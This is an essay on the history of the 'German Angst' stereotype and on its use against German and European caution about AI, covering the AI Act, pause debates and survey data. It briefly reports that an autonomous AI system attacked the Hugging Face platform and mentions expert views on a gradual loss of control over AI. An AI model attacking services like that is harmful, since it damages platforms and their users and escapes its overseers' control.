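# "German Angst" and AI: the stereotype used against German and European caution

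## What does "German Angst" mean, and where does the phrase come from?

"German Angst" refers to the claim that Germans as a nation are unusually fearful and hesitant. Both English speakers and Germans use the phrase, and Germans usually leave it in English. Critics first applied it to West German worries about dying forests, nuclear missiles and nuclear power, then to German reluctance to fight in Iraq, and more recently to German doubts about artificial intelligence. In 2016 the news magazine *Der Spiegel* called it proverbial and described it as a sort of indifferent scepticism and worry about the future. Filatkina and Bergmann (2021), in *Angstkonstruktion*, quote that passage as typical of a press that often presents fear as the national emotion.

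When people argue about AI, they keep returning to the EU AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024. The law sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and requires measures like testing and human oversight for high-risk uses such as hiring. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots.

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the letter in March 2023. It called on all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it, as did Elon Musk, but no major laboratory paused its training.

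### Angst, Furcht and the English "angst"

In German, Angst is an everyday word for fear, including fear of spiders, exams and the dentist. English speakers don't use "angst" for any of these fears.

The philosophers Søren Kierkegaard and Martin Heidegger distinguished Angst, a diffuse feeling with no definite object, from Furcht, the other common German word for fear, which does have one. The psychiatrist Peter Zwanzger makes the same distinction in APuZ (2025), the journal of Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education, and gives a dog, a burglar and a poisonous snake as objects of Furcht. But the historian Frank Biess, in *Republik der Angst* (2019), cites lexical studies in which ordinary German speakers use the two words interchangeably.

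The linguist Anna Wierzbicka (1998), in *Angst*, places the German word roughly between "anxiety" and "fear", with a touch of existential insecurity, and finds it much more common than *Furcht*. She looks for its roots in Martin Luther's language and theology. Filatkina and Bergmann report that in Luther's Bible of 1545, *Angst* is still the rarer of the two words and mostly means bodily tightness or distress, and that the drift towards its modern sense had begun before Luther. These findings give Wierzbicka's theory little support. How often people use a word is also weak evidence of how frightened they are.

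Sources differ on when English borrowed the word "angst", and the date depends largely on when one stops counting it as foreign. *The fall and rise of German angst* (2019), by the historian Klaus Neumann, gives the 1920s and mentions Freud and Heidegger. The Online Etymology Dictionary gives 1944 but notes that George Eliot used the German word in 1849.

English speakers mainly borrowed the sense of Angst as fear without an object. In German, a person can also have Angst about something specific, such as a missile base. Calling that fear "German angst" leaves out the missile base and makes the fear sound like a mood. West Germans had done the same thing in their own language. Biess notes that postwar speakers dismissed some fears as neurotic, groundless Angst and upheld others as justified Furcht.

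### From "deutsche Angst" to "German Angst"

The idea is older than the English phrase and began in Germany. In 1947 Dieter Sattler, a Bavarian politician concerned with culture, crossed the Swiss border near Schaffhausen and noticed the faces of people who lived without fear. His article about the experience, "Die deutsche Angst", described fear as a German illness. Biess considers it one of many such self-diagnoses after the war.

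After the Second World War, many Germans expected revenge from the victors, from Jewish survivors or from former forced labourers. The Cold War added the fear of another war. Biess, writing in APuZ, cites polls that the Allensbach Institute ran for Konrad Adenauer's government, which kept some of them secret. At the start of 1950, 53 percent of West Germans expected a new world war that year. In July 1954, 72 percent did not feel safe from nuclear attack. By 1958, the share expecting war soon had fallen to 20 percent. Little of this fear reached public debate, because politicians who remembered the mass enthusiasm for Hitler distrusted emotion and valued sobriety. Even the campaigners against nuclear weapons in the 1950s presented their protest as reasoned objection.

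Other fears followed. Neumann's review of Biess's book lists the French Foreign Legion's recruitment of young Germans, a new war, and the replacement of workers by robots. The fear of robots, from the 1960s, is the closest precedent for today's German worries about AI, and it subsided like the others.

Meanwhile, showing fear was becoming more acceptable. Health insurers began to pay for psychotherapy in 1968, and by the 1970s many West Germans saw expressing feelings openly as a sign of health. The environmental and peace movements regarded fear as a rational response to a real threat. Biess, who was 17 in 1983, remembers being almost proud of his fear.

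Two nuclear disputes gave outsiders their picture of the frightened German. The first was over power stations at sites such as Wyhl and Brokdorf. The second was over NATO's plan to station American Pershing II and cruise missiles in West Germany if talks on the Soviet SS-20 missiles failed. The plan set off the largest protest movement in the Federal Republic's history. NATO deployed the missiles anyway and the movement faded, though in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty, which abolished that class of weapon.

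Neumann and Biess both date outsiders' talk of a peculiar German angst to this decade. The German writer Hans Magnus Enzensberger had complained earlier, in 1978, when he attacked what looked like a national fixation on the apocalypse and asked for "a little less fear of one's own fear".

The best-known definition of the phrase dates from the Gulf War of 1991. Germany declined to send troops against Saddam Hussein and paid instead, a policy that former foreign minister Hans-Dietrich Genscher later defended in *Checkbook Diplomacy in 1991* (1995). On 26 January, more than 200,000 people demonstrated in Bonn. Otto Graf Lambsdorff, leader of the liberal Free Democrats and a former minister under Chancellor Helmut Kohl, explained the mood to the *New York Times*. As Neumann recounts, he defined German angst as "the fear of losing things hitherto taken for granted", meaning political, social and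 even ecological stability. He thought the demonstrators' motto, "We won't let our future be destroyed", expressed it best.

This definition is more careful than most later ones because it specifies what people feared to lose. But nothing in it is specific to Germany, since comfortable people in any country might feel the same fear.

The demonstrators did not speak for all Germans, so the crowd in Bonn was a poor guide to the national character. According to German History in Documents and Images' *Protest against the Iraq War (January 26, 1991)*, 49 percent of Germans in one survey considered a war against Iraq to be just. The Los Angeles Times' *Inaction and Protests Discomforting to Bonn* reported polls suggesting that a large, silent majority supported the coalition.

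Writers then began using the word for whatever seemed to be wrong with Germany. A Spanish writer in *Política Exterior* (1992) used "angst" for the mood after unification, a mixture of despair, frustration, unease and disenchantment. A columnist in the *Los Angeles Times* (1994) accused the tabloid *Bild* of stoking "the national Angst" every day.

### The calm years

The 2008 financial crisis brought the worst recession since the 1930s, and unemployment rose, but Germans did not fit the stereotype. In a 2009 essay in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*'s magazine, the *New York Times* journalist Roger Cohen described a country whose lack of fear was "bordering on carefreeness" and suggested that the world get used to these new Germans. Neumann also cites the cheerful World Cup summer of 2006 and the euro crisis, when Germans grumbled but did not predict doom. By 2019 Neumann thought that angst had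 returned, now about Donald Trump, climate change, migrants and, above all, the far right.

German Angst looks more like a response to circumstances than a fixed trait, since it disappeared for most of a decade that included a banking crash and a currency crisis. That period doesn't settle the question, though, because observers can interpret the same event as a sign of either calm or Angst. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Angela Merkel's government ordered the phased closure of Germany's nuclear plants. Neumann counts the aftermath as calm, since few Germans worried about their energy supply. A supporter of nuclear power would call the closure itself a case of German Angst.

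The stereotype outlasted the calm. In *Germans and "German Angst"*, an ironic column for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle, Peter Zudeick (2012) listed mad cow disease, bird flu, Google Street View and nuclear power as the usual examples of German fears. Zudeick wrote that Germany's neighbours laugh at these fears, though perhaps less heartily since Fukushima.

### Inherited trauma or political weapon?

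The best-known psychological explanation comes from the journalist Sabine Bode's 2006 book *Die deutsche Krankheit – German Angst* ("The German Illness"), which traces the trait to the Second World War. Bode argues that children who lived through bombing and flight, or grew up with dead or damaged fathers, never came to terms with their experiences and passed their insecurity on to their own children. In her view, this produced a society that clings to safety and dreads change. Other authors have written similarly about the "war children" and "war grandchildren".

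Biess objects that writers in this literature infer a collective psyche from individual cases, many of them from a small group of educated West German men, often ones who had been in therapy. Some suppose that Germans could not speak of their own suffering after 1945, although expulsion, captivity and the bombing were constant topics. They also project today's concept of trauma onto people who did not have that concept. In APuZ, Biess says more bluntly that such theses cannot be shown empirically and don't explain much.

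The war may well have left psychological damage. Biess's account also begins with the war, but it explains the fear through memory. Germans who had seen democracy collapse and cities burn had reason to think that it could happen again, and this shaped how they imagined the future. Neumann, who grew up near the border with East Germany, is a good example. His parents kept tinned food in the cellar, and when he was eleven his father announced that war was imminent. His father had been in the Wehrmacht at seventeen, and his mother had lost her home in an air raid. One can call that inherited trauma, but ordinary family conversation seems enough to explain it.

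Biess also argues in APuZ that the label "German Angst" arose in a particular situation and for a political purpose. When the peace movement mobilised again over the Iraq wars of 1991 and 2003, mostly conservative critics in Germany and abroad denounced German military restraint as pathological fear. By treating the environmental and peace movements as collective neurosis, the critics avoided answering what the protesters had said about reactors or missiles. This account puts the decisive moment later than Biess's 2019 book, which describes foreigners mocking German Angst in the 1980s. Both accounts are probably right, with a loose joke becoming a stock accusation in 1991.

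The political account is the better supported of the two, since one can check who used the phrase and against whom. It fits Lambsdorff well, as he was a pro-market liberal explaining away a peace demonstration. But it fits Enzensberger badly because he was no conservative, and Sattler badly because he was describing a defeated population and had no protest movement to discredit. Even if conservatives coined the phrase to discredit protesters, they could still have been right that Germans worried more than others.

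Biess, who elsewhere defends fear as useful to a democracy, goes further and argues that the Germans once called neurotic now look rational about both nuclear power and Iraq. That is easy to accept for the 2003 invasion, but less so for the 1991 war, which had a United Nations mandate and reversed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. Germans also still disagree about whether leaving nuclear power was wise.

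### Waldsterben, the standard example

People who want to show that German fears come to nothing usually cite Waldsterben, "forest death". The historian Birgit Metzger reconstructs the affair in *»Erst stirbt der Wald, dann du!«* (2015). Around 1980 forest scientists warned that the forests could die completely within a few years unless industry, power stations and traffic sharply cut the exhaust gases that caused acid rain. The press took up the warning, and by the summer of 1982 Waldsterben ranked first among the country's environmental problems in a news agency's poll. People spoke of an "ecological Hiroshima". A 1989 television film showed the Black Forest of 2010 as a nearly treeless steppe.

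Kohl, the first Green members of parliament, conservative conservationists and leading scientists all worried about the forest. Kohl's centre-right government adopted an action programme called "Save the Forest", paid for research and regular surveys of the trees, and brought in national and European limits on air pollution that proved effective.

The forests did not die. By 2014 Germany's wooded area had even grown slightly.

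Some people therefore call Waldsterben a false alarm raised by careless scientists or hysterical journalists, and some of these critics also compare it to climate change. Others call it a success in which the public recognised a danger, the government cut emissions, and the forest survived.

The forest's survival doesn't show which view is right, because the original warning was conditional. Scientists had said that the trees would die *unless* emissions fell, and emissions fell. Settling the question would require knowing what the pollution was doing to the trees, and experts disagree about that. According to Metzger, many forest scientists hold that air pollutants did serious harm in the 1980s and still do some, and a few think that the predictions would have come true without the emission cuts. Others had concluded by the 1990s that drought years and frost explained most of the damage,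 and that even the worst case would have killed trees only in certain regions. Most of the profession came to agree that a general forest death had not been under way or imminent, but the exact chain of causes remains unresolved.

The forecast was probably too pessimistic, but the measures it prompted were still worth having. Each side is reluctant to admit the part that supports the other.

The comparison with neighbouring countries is better evidence about Germans in particular than what happened to the trees. Scientists observed similar damage in France, but the debate there took a very different course, and people argued over the damage most intensely in West Germany. Smoke damage to forests had also been familiar since the nineteenth century, but the attention it received in the 1980s was new. Metzger reviews explanations that have little to do with the state of the trees, including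 a general mood of crisis, strong protest movements and the forest's old place in German national feeling. Biess recalls walking in the Swabian woods as a teenager, convinced that they were dying but unable to find the damage.

That is about the best case for the stereotype, since the hazard was real and the reaction to it was stronger in West Germany than elsewhere. It doesn't support the claim that the phrase was only a way for conservatives to attack environmentalists, because on this occasion the conservatives were alarmed too.

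### Still in use

The phrase is still in use. In September 2026 the Walsroder Zeitung's *Hilft die „German Angst“ Putins Krieg?* (2026) discussed a podcast in which an Austrian interviewer brought up "this wonderful term" German Angst when asking why Russia aims so much of its hybrid warfare at Germany. The guest, Colonel Markus Reisner of the Austrian army, agreed that Germany was the vulnerable link and that the Kremlin was trying to sow fear there. Biess, whom the newspaper also consulted, again called German Angst a historical phenomenon, not a neurotic one. In the same season the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, published *Actually, maybe* (2026), a commentary on the troubles of Chancellor Friedrich Merz's unpopular government. Its subtitle was "How German Angst could become Europe's nightmare".

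## Who uses the phrase against AI caution, and for what purpose?

The phrase had reached the AI debate by 26 June 2021, when Kristian Kersting, a professor of machine learning at the Technical University of Darmstadt, used it in his AI column for the finance section of the daily *Die Welt*. In his own English version of the column, *The German AI Angst*, Kersting (2021) takes German Angst to mean "hesitance and lack of assertiveness" on matters that seem critical. He thought it was holding back German AI, and he wanted more political support for research and a public that knew what AI was. He was not arguing against regulation.

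Kersting describes a meeting at the Federal Ministry of Economics about large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The hosts began by asking the invited researchers why such models deserved funding at all, which Kersting found rather smug. The question looks short-sighted now, since ChatGPT came out seventeen months later, but a ministry that spends taxpayers' money has every right to ask it.

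Kersting had other grievances about money. Researchers in Darmstadt and Tübingen had proposed a project on AI in public administration with the start-up Aleph Alpha, under the European cloud programme GAIA-X, and the proposal failed without a hearing. Darmstadt is Kersting's own university, so he wasn't neutral. He also cited Rafael Laguna, head of the Federal Agency for Disruptive Innovation, who complained that Germany was losing time on federal budget rules while the United States and China pulled ahead. These budget rules were the only rules Kersting criticised. He did not mention the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed two months earlier.

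The rest of the column is about ignorance about AI. A former board member of the railway company Deutsche Bahn had said in a podcast that AI is half machine learning and half reinforcement learning. Kersting pointed out that reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through rewards and penalties, is part of machine learning. He recommended free online courses, popular books and more television like the comedian Carolin Kebekus's show, which had just spent almost eight minutes on AI. He also liked the Christian Democrats' idea of a large AI campus, which he hoped would stand for a European path "based on our democratic values".

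These examples show little fear. Indifference would explain both the ministry's doubt that the technology was worth paying for and the railway executive's muddled definition. Kersting's subtitle mentions "diffuse anxieties", but nobody in the column is anxious about AI, and Kersting uses "German Angst" mostly as a catchy name for a lack of ambition.

### Consultants, software sellers and a magazine cover

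Later examples come largely from people who sell AI. Anna Rüde worked on new business and "AI transformation" at the consultancy Artefact. Her slides for a 2024 talk, *KI & German Angst*, listed technologies that had once frightened people, including the railway, electric light, vaccination, computers and nuclear fission. Her main example was the first car, which contemporaries called loud, smelly and too fast, and the authorities kept off public roads. She concluded that fear only slows change and never stops it, and that frightened people don't even enter the competition.

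Nearly everything on the list prevailed, which makes this conclusion look safer than it is. Nuclear fission is an exception, at least in Germany, where its opponents got the power stations closed.

Rüde granted that some uses of AI can be frightening, such as a 2023 experiment in which Meta decoded images from people's brain activity. Other slides covered the use of AI to control a society, pick out minorities and build weapons. In the same talk in which she used the phrase, she asked politicians for a rulebook to protect "our values" and for freedom to innovate and make mistakes. She recommended "controlled confrontation with AI" to companies, which sounds like therapy for a phobia. Her closing message was "MACHN!", dialect for "do it!", which suits the interests of a consultancy that earns money when clients adopt AI.

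The software vendor Qymatix used the phrase for a similar purpose in a blog post, *Is Germany too Sceptical for Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace?*, which concerns German attitudes to AI at work rather than the law. Qymatix says the term comes up "again and again" in specialist discussions of AI. If so, people may say it at conferences and sales meetings much more often than they print it, and published examples would understate how often people use it.

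The phrase came up again in April 2026, when *Der Spiegel* ran a cover asking "Wie dumm macht uns KI?" ("How stupid is AI making us?"). The AI commentator @kimmonismus objected on X that no big publisher had yet asked on its cover "what possibilities AI enables for a good future". gentic.news' *German Media's AI 'Stupidity' Cover Sparks Debate on National Tech Pessimism* (2026), an AI-generated article, presents this as an accusation of German Angst. But the parts of the post it quotes don't include the phrase, so the label may well come from the website rather than from @kimmonismus.

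The same gentic.news article comes closer than the other examples to using the phrase against the EU AI Act. It traces Germany's and Europe's focus on the law to German Angst, and reports critics' fear that too much precaution will stifle innovation and drive start-ups away. It also concedes that many experts want robust rules. German Angst is a weak explanation for a law of the whole European Union, since most member states have no reputation for Angst. The article is also inconsistent, because it treats concern about AI risk as a national anxiety in Germany but praises Britain's work on AI safety as coming from "a position of leadership and opportunity".

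General searches found no politician, investor, American official or major newspaper using the phrase against AI caution between 2023 and 2026, and nobody using it to dismiss a pause or warnings about superintelligence. A longer search might find examples, particularly in speeches and social media posts. The known users are a professor who wanted research funding, two businesses that wanted customers and a website written by software. In 1991, by contrast, a party leader used the phrase to explain a peace demonstration to the *New York Times*.

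### Risk aversion without the label

German politicians do make related complaints about AI. Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister in Chancellor Friedrich Merz's government, which wants to loosen the AI Act, began a Bundestag speech on 20 March 2026 with the story of a young founder from Munich whose AI makes production up to 20 percent more efficient. He said her first customer was an American company because the legal framework there was quicker and easier to deal with. Wildberger (2026), in *Zur Durchführung der EU-Verordnung über KI*, warned that if Germany regulated away every risk in advance, others would set the standards and Europeans would have no chance to build in their own values.

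Wildberger never used the phrase "German Angst", though his remarks could easily be summarised as an attack on it. He was introducing a bill to put the AI Act into effect in Germany. The bill named the authorities that would supervise AI and gave the Federal Network Agency a coordinating role and a complaints office for citizens. He objected to expensive extras and a new "super-authority", but said that well-made European rules could be an advantage for business.

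He also told the Bundestag that he took people's worries about AI very seriously. He said AI would change the labour market, so productivity gains had to reach ordinary people. He warned that children who leave their thinking to chatbots would lose creativity, resilience and moral judgement. *Der Spiegel* put roughly the same warning on its cover a month later. He also said "Safety is our moat", meaning that trustworthy products would protect German firms from competitors in fields such as health care.

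By November Wildberger sounded less patient. At the government's digital summit in Berlin, he placed people who point to the risks of AI in "Team No" and invited everyone to join him in "Team Yes", according to *Ein Digitalminister auf Mission* (Menhard, 2026), a report for the Catholic news agency KNA. Menhard also writes that he regards such people as *Bedenkenträger*, a German put-down for those who always have reservations, though this appears to be a paraphrase. Menhard is critical of Wildberger and complains that the organisers left out civil society groups or moved them to side events.

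People can use "Team No", like "German Angst", instead of answering a warning. But "Team No" doesn't describe Germans as a nation, since Wildberger was asking other Germans to change teams.

The think tank Republik21 (R21) comes closer to offering a theory of the national mood. R21 describes its politics as *bürgerlich*, roughly centre-right, and its board includes the historian Andreas Rödder and the former family minister Kristina Schröder. *Diagnosen für Deutschland* (Berman, Breyer and colleagues, 2025), a manifesto with 22 signatories, argues that a "culture of vulnerability" has displaced individual achievement and responsibility. It says Germans have become more averse to risk as a result and have given the state ever more powers to protect them.

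On AI, Berman and colleagues accuse Europe of concentrating on warding off risks that are often "minimal or theoretical", and say that excessive duties of prevention are choking innovation and investment. They don't say which risks they mean or how they judged their size, so the claim is hard to test. They don't name the AI Act, but they single out European data protection law for revision because, in their view, it obstructs data processing when it should punish misuse. They also want cheap energy for data centres and a return to nuclear power.

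The manifesto doesn't contain the phrase "German Angst", and its signatories think that Germany used to be dynamic but no longer is. Someone who believes that German Angst is a fixed national trait would have to disagree that Germany was ever dynamic.

Business people also talk about risk aversion, usually in their own companies. Ishansh Gupta, who leads AI and digitalisation at BMW, told DW (Deutsche Welle) that German firms try to perfect their AI products before releasing them, while Chinese and American firms release imperfect versions and learn from users. As a result, AI projects in Germany often get stuck at the pilot stage. This criticism is specific and can be checked, and it is about perfectionism more than fear. Carmakers have good reasons to be perfectionist because faulty cars can kill people, but those reasons are weaker for software that only schedules maintenance.

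Critics of regulation can make their case without appealing to national psychology. *Ifo* (2026), a news report, describes an October 2026 warning from the ifo economic research institute in Munich that Germany could lose a considerable part of the economic value it might gain from AI if access to training data became more restricted. One can dispute that estimate by examining the data and model behind it, which is not possible with a remark about the German character.

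### Arguments against a pause

Urs Gasser, a professor of public policy at the Technical University of Munich who had previously run Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, opposed the Future of Life Institute's letter within two weeks of its publication. In the university's interview *A freeze in training artificial intelligence won't help* (2023), dated 3 April, he agreed with the signatories that probably nobody knows how to train extremely powerful AI so that it is always reliable, honest and harmless. But he thought a six-month pause would not bring anyone closer to knowing, could not be enforced worldwide, and was too short to introduce the rules the letter called for.

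Gasser also thought the letter drew attention to the wrong problems. It referred to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, and the successors to GPT-4, when ChatGPT was already spreading misinformation and bias. He preferred to ban some uses, such as autonomous weapons, and manage the risks of everything else from development through use. Requirements would be stricter where more was at stake. He considered the AI Act the right approach and suggested that the letter's prominent signatories pressure the US Congress instead.

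A supporter of the pause could reply that only a few laboratories could train such models in 2023, so a pause would not have needed to bind the whole world. People can settle parts of this disagreement by counting laboratories and chips. Gasser rejected the pause but wanted regulation, so his position is also a problem for anyone who uses "German Angst" against both.

The idea of slowing down returned in September 2026, this time from within the industry. Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of powerful models after an autonomous AI system attacked the platform Hugging Face. He proposed giving outside inspectors broad access to the leading American companies, setting common rules among democracies, and coordinating the pace of development worldwide, with a possible halt if dangers appeared. OpenAI and Google agreed with much of this.

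B.T.'s *Tyskland tror ikke på begrænsning af kunstig intelligens* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that a spokesperson for Wildberger's ministry in Germany said on 14 September that a halt in development was not a viable solution for Europe, which needed development to strengthen its digital sovereignty. *Bundesregierung gegen Drosselung der KI-Entwicklung in Europa* (2026), a German news item from the same day, also describes the government as sceptical. This is the reverse of the stereotype, since Americans were urging caution and the German government was resisting it. The ministry's concern about Europe's dependence on foreign technology is fair, but it doesn't answer Amodei's worry about safety, and he had proposed a halt only as one possible measure.

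In *Verlangsamte KI-Forschung nötig?*, Hagendorff, Hennig and colleagues (2026) assessed Amodei's proposal for the Science Media Center Germany, which collects expert comments for journalists. Thilo Hagendorff, who leads an AI safety research group at the University of Stuttgart, thought the direction was right but doubted the plan would work. Amodei wanted the United States to extend its lead over China, and Hagendorff saw little chance of combining a national arms race with a coordinated slowdown. He dismissed the ten percent estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity as false precision, since no method leads to that number. He considered a sudden takeover unlikely, but a gradual loss of control through many small incidents likely. He also pointed out that Germany has no professorship devoted to AI safety in the narrow sense, which fits poorly with the stereotype of a country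 obsessed with the dangers.

Other German critics suspected the companies' motives. Lagozinski (2026), in the article *Debatte über künstliche Intelligenz* for the left-wing daily *taz*, wrote that experts saw no altruism behind the call to slow down. Rudl (2026), in *Verantwortungslose KI-Panik*, a commentary for the digital rights site netzpolitik.org, complained that the industry had spent years warning about a technology it had itself let loose, while setting the terms of the debate. Rudl's title, which means "irresponsible AI panic", refers to the industry's own panic, and he wants the companies to take real responsibility.

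This suspicion seems to be the more common German way of dismissing superintelligence. Fersen (2026), in *Die Verwechslung von Warnung und Werbung*, traces it to a 2023 commentary, also on netzpolitik.org, which called AI hype the best marketing tech companies could wish for. He says large parts of the German public now treat talk of superintelligence as Silicon Valley advertising. Fersen accepts that companies use the word to sell things, and cites Mark Zuckerberg's 2025 promise of "personal superintelligence for everyone". But he thinks people who dismiss the warnings as advertising are helping the accelerationists, so his complaint is that Germans worry too little.

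## Are Germans and their governments more cautious about AI than others?

In the big surveys of 2025 and 2026, Germans worried about AI less than Americans and Britons did. They were also unenthusiastic about it, and most did not want it to choose job applicants or diagnose illness. Whether Germans appear cautious therefore depends on the survey question.

### Worry about AI

YouGov polled nine Western countries online in August 2025, with 2,316 respondents in Germany and between about 900 and 2,200 in each of the others. According to *AI in Germany*, a trade website's summary, 34 percent of Germans had a positive view of AI, 28 percent a negative one and 36 percent mixed feelings. YouGov also asked whether the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, and Germans thought so by 35 percent to 24, according to *Public adoption sentiment feelings and regulatory demands on AI*, YouGov's own paper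 by English, Posthofen and colleagues. More Americans thought the risks were greater, Britons and the French were split, and only the Spanish and the Danes were clearly more positive than the Germans.

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, got a similar result using a different method. Between January and April 2025, its interviewers telephoned people in Germany, France, Italy and Britain and asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both (Pew Research Center, *How People Around the World View AI*, 2025). In Germany 29 percent were more concerned than excited, the lowest share among the ten European countries in the 25-country survey (Pew Research Center, *Topline questionnaire*, 2025).

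| Percent of adults, 2025 | Germany | US | Britain | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center) | 29 | 50 | 39 | 35 | 50 |
| AI's benefits outweigh its risks (English and colleagues) | 35 | 25 | 28 | 31 | 36 |
| AI's risks outweigh its benefits (English and colleagues) | 24 | 36 | 31 | 27 | 22 |
| Trust own country to regulate AI effectively (Pew Research Center) | 70 | 44 | 57 | 47 | 37 |

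Italians were as worried about AI as Americans in Pew's survey, but more favourable towards it than Germans in YouGov's. Despite the Pew result, nobody talks about "Italian Angst". The inconsistency between the surveys is a good reason not to read much into small differences between countries. Germany's position relative to the United States and Britain is more reliable because it was the same in both surveys.

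Most Germans (53 percent) told Pew that they were equally concerned and excited. One could fairly count them as worried too, which brings the German total to 82 percent. That is about the middle of the European range and not far below the American figure of 88 percent. Germans don't look unusually fearful by this measure, and they look calm if one counts only people who are more concerned than excited.

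In 2026 the pollster Mandate asked nearly 14,000 people in nine countries about AI, and the results support the same conclusion. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reports that 50 percent of Americans and 46 percent of Britons said AI was already having a negative effect on society, compared with 35 percent across the seven continental countries. When asked about the merits of AI, 41 percent of Germans gave a neutral answer or said they didn't know, slightly fewer than in France or Italy. The French seem to be the most pessimistic in continental Europe. In YouGov's *European Political Monthly*, 44 percent of them expected AI to harm society and 31 percent expected it to help.

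Germans worry more about AI's effect on jobs in general than about their own jobs. In the August 2025 survey, 57 percent of Germans expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created, but 78 percent of those in work were unconcerned about their current one. The British, Americans and Australians were more pessimistic about employment.

Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, published the most alarming German figures in November. Its *Deutsche wünschen sich mehr KI-Sicherheit* (2026) found that almost half of Germans fear that AI could wipe out humanity, and 92 percent want an emergency off switch for all AI systems. Bitkom asked only Germans, so the survey can't show whether this apparent KI-Angst (fear of AI) is stronger in Germany than elsewhere. Most respondents still saw AI as more of an opportunity than a risk. An off switch is also easy to favour when the question mentions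 no drawbacks.

A pollster can easily make the same public look terrified of AI or relaxed about it by changing the wording of the question. In 2025 YouGov gave people in nine countries a list of possible causes of human extinction and let them pick up to three. On average 13 percent picked robots or AI, and 14 percent picked bees dying out. The share who believe that AI could kill everyone may be higher, because a person can believe that and still pick nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic as more likely causes.

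The insurer R+V has surveyed Germans' general fears 35 times. Rising living costs ranked first in 2026, at 59 percent, according to R+V (2026). The overall level of fear stayed low, as RTL's *Davor haben die Menschen in Deutschland 2026 am meisten Angst* (2026) reports, and the headline of Euronews' *Kosten* (2026) listed costs, migration and trust in politics, but not AI. DW's *German fears* (2025) contrasted the previous year's survey with the idea of "German angst" and reported that Germans were noticeably less fearful, despite the war in Ukraine, inflation and Donald Trump. R+V doesn't survey the French, so its results can't show whether Germans are more anxious than they are. The results can be used to compare Germans over time, and they show that general anxiety was fairly low during the years when chatbots spread.

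### Use, comfort and enthusiasm

The better evidence for German reluctance comes from Ipsos, another polling company, which questioned 23,532 people online in 32 countries in March and April 2026, including about 1,000 in Germany. Ipsos (2026) asked how comfortable people would feel if AI mainly carried out various tasks. Most Germans were comfortable with AI in online search (61 percent) and with AI taking restaurant orders (51 percent). Fewer were comfortable with AI diagnosing illness (32 percent), helping to manage their money (29 percent), serving national security (27 percent) or screening job applicants (24 percent). On nearly all of these, Germany ranked among the last countries.

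Canada, France and the Netherlands usually ranked at the bottom with Germany. These are rich Western countries, and Robert Grimm, who directs political and social research at Ipsos in Germany, describes the main divide as regional. People in the Asia-Pacific region and South America tend to see AI as a source of economic progress, while Europeans and North Americans are more cautious. Grimm thinks people's views of AI depend partly on how they see their own country's future. If so, pessimism about the German economy may be lowering the German figures. Only 21 percent of Germans expected AI to help the economy.

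Reluctance about particular tasks is also different from general fear. Ipsos asked whether products and services that use AI made people nervous, and 41 percent of Germans said yes, down from 46 percent a year earlier. The share who found such products exciting also fell, from 45 percent to 37 percent. If fear had caused the drop in excitement, nervousness would presumably have risen. People seem instead to have lost interest, or to have found that the products did less for them than advertised. Only 38 percent of working Germans said AI tools had saved them time at work in the past year, the lowest share in the survey, compared with an average of 62 percent. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* finds nervousness mainly in the English-speaking countries, with the United States, Canada, Australia and Britain all more nervous and less excited than most.

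These opinions also change too quickly for a national trait to explain them. Ipsos has asked for several years whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the share of Germans who agreed rose by 12 percentage points between 2022 and 2025. It then fell by 12 points in a single year, from 49 percent to 37. The novelty of ChatGPT may have caused the rise, and experience of it the fall, but Ipsos did not test either explanation.

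Attitudes to technology in general have been steadier. The German academy of engineering, acatech, has tracked them since 2017, and its *TechnikRadar 2026* (2026) finds slightly less faith that technology can solve society's main problems, but no growing pessimism. This is some evidence against another common German reproach, *Technikfeindlichkeit* (hostility to technology). Acatech concludes that Germans accept AI as a tool but not as a decision-maker, which fits the Ipsos figures on diagnosis and hiring.

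Germans use AI at work less than people in many other countries. heise's *International comparison* reports that the University of Melbourne and the auditing firm KPMG found in 2025 that about 42 percent of German employees knowingly used AI in their jobs, compared with 58 percent worldwide. The figure was around 49 percent in Austria and just under two thirds in Switzerland. Shared language and culture evidently don't produce the same habits, so the reasons may lie in the companies. KPMG's *Between everyday life and concern* (2025) reports that the same researchers found that 66 percent of Germans used AI somewhere in their lives, but only 32 percent were willing to trust it. KPMG says this level of trust is well below the international average and blames a lack of knowledge and rules.

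Low use is a poor measure of fear. Mandate found that only 37 percent of Britons used a chatbot every week, against 47 percent of Americans and 65 percent of Spaniards. German factories also use AI more than average, according to the network supplier Cisco, which sells to them. *Der Kanzler und das KI-»Korsett«* (Edinger, 2026), an article for the left-wing daily *junge Welt*, cites Cisco's finding that 65 percent of German industrial firms used AI in production, compared with 61 percent in the EU and 56 percent worldwide. Germany includes both office workers who never open a chatbot and car-parts makers that use AI to inspect every weld, so no single adjective describes how the country approaches AI.

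### Trust in government and support for regulation

Contrary to the stereotype of German Angst, Germans were less likely to support AI regulation than people in any other country except Romania in a YouGov survey from late 2025. The survey asked people to choose between effective government regulation, even if it slowed AI down, and free development with less regulation. A majority in every country chose regulation, including 78 percent in Britain, 71 percent in the United States and 59 percent in Germany. Germany also had one of the largest minorities in favour of free development, at 19 percent.

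This doesn't prove that Germans are bolder than the British. Germany already has the AI Act, whereas Britain and the United States have no comparable national law. People may ask less urgently for a law they already have, and may feel that someone is taking care of the issue. Pew found that 70 percent of Germans trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively and 71 percent trusted the EU to do so, the highest figure for the EU among the European countries surveyed. Americans and Italians had much less confidence in their own governments and were much more worried. Trust could plausibly reduce worry, but with only a handful of countries to compare, both could depend on something else, such as how people feel about politics in general.

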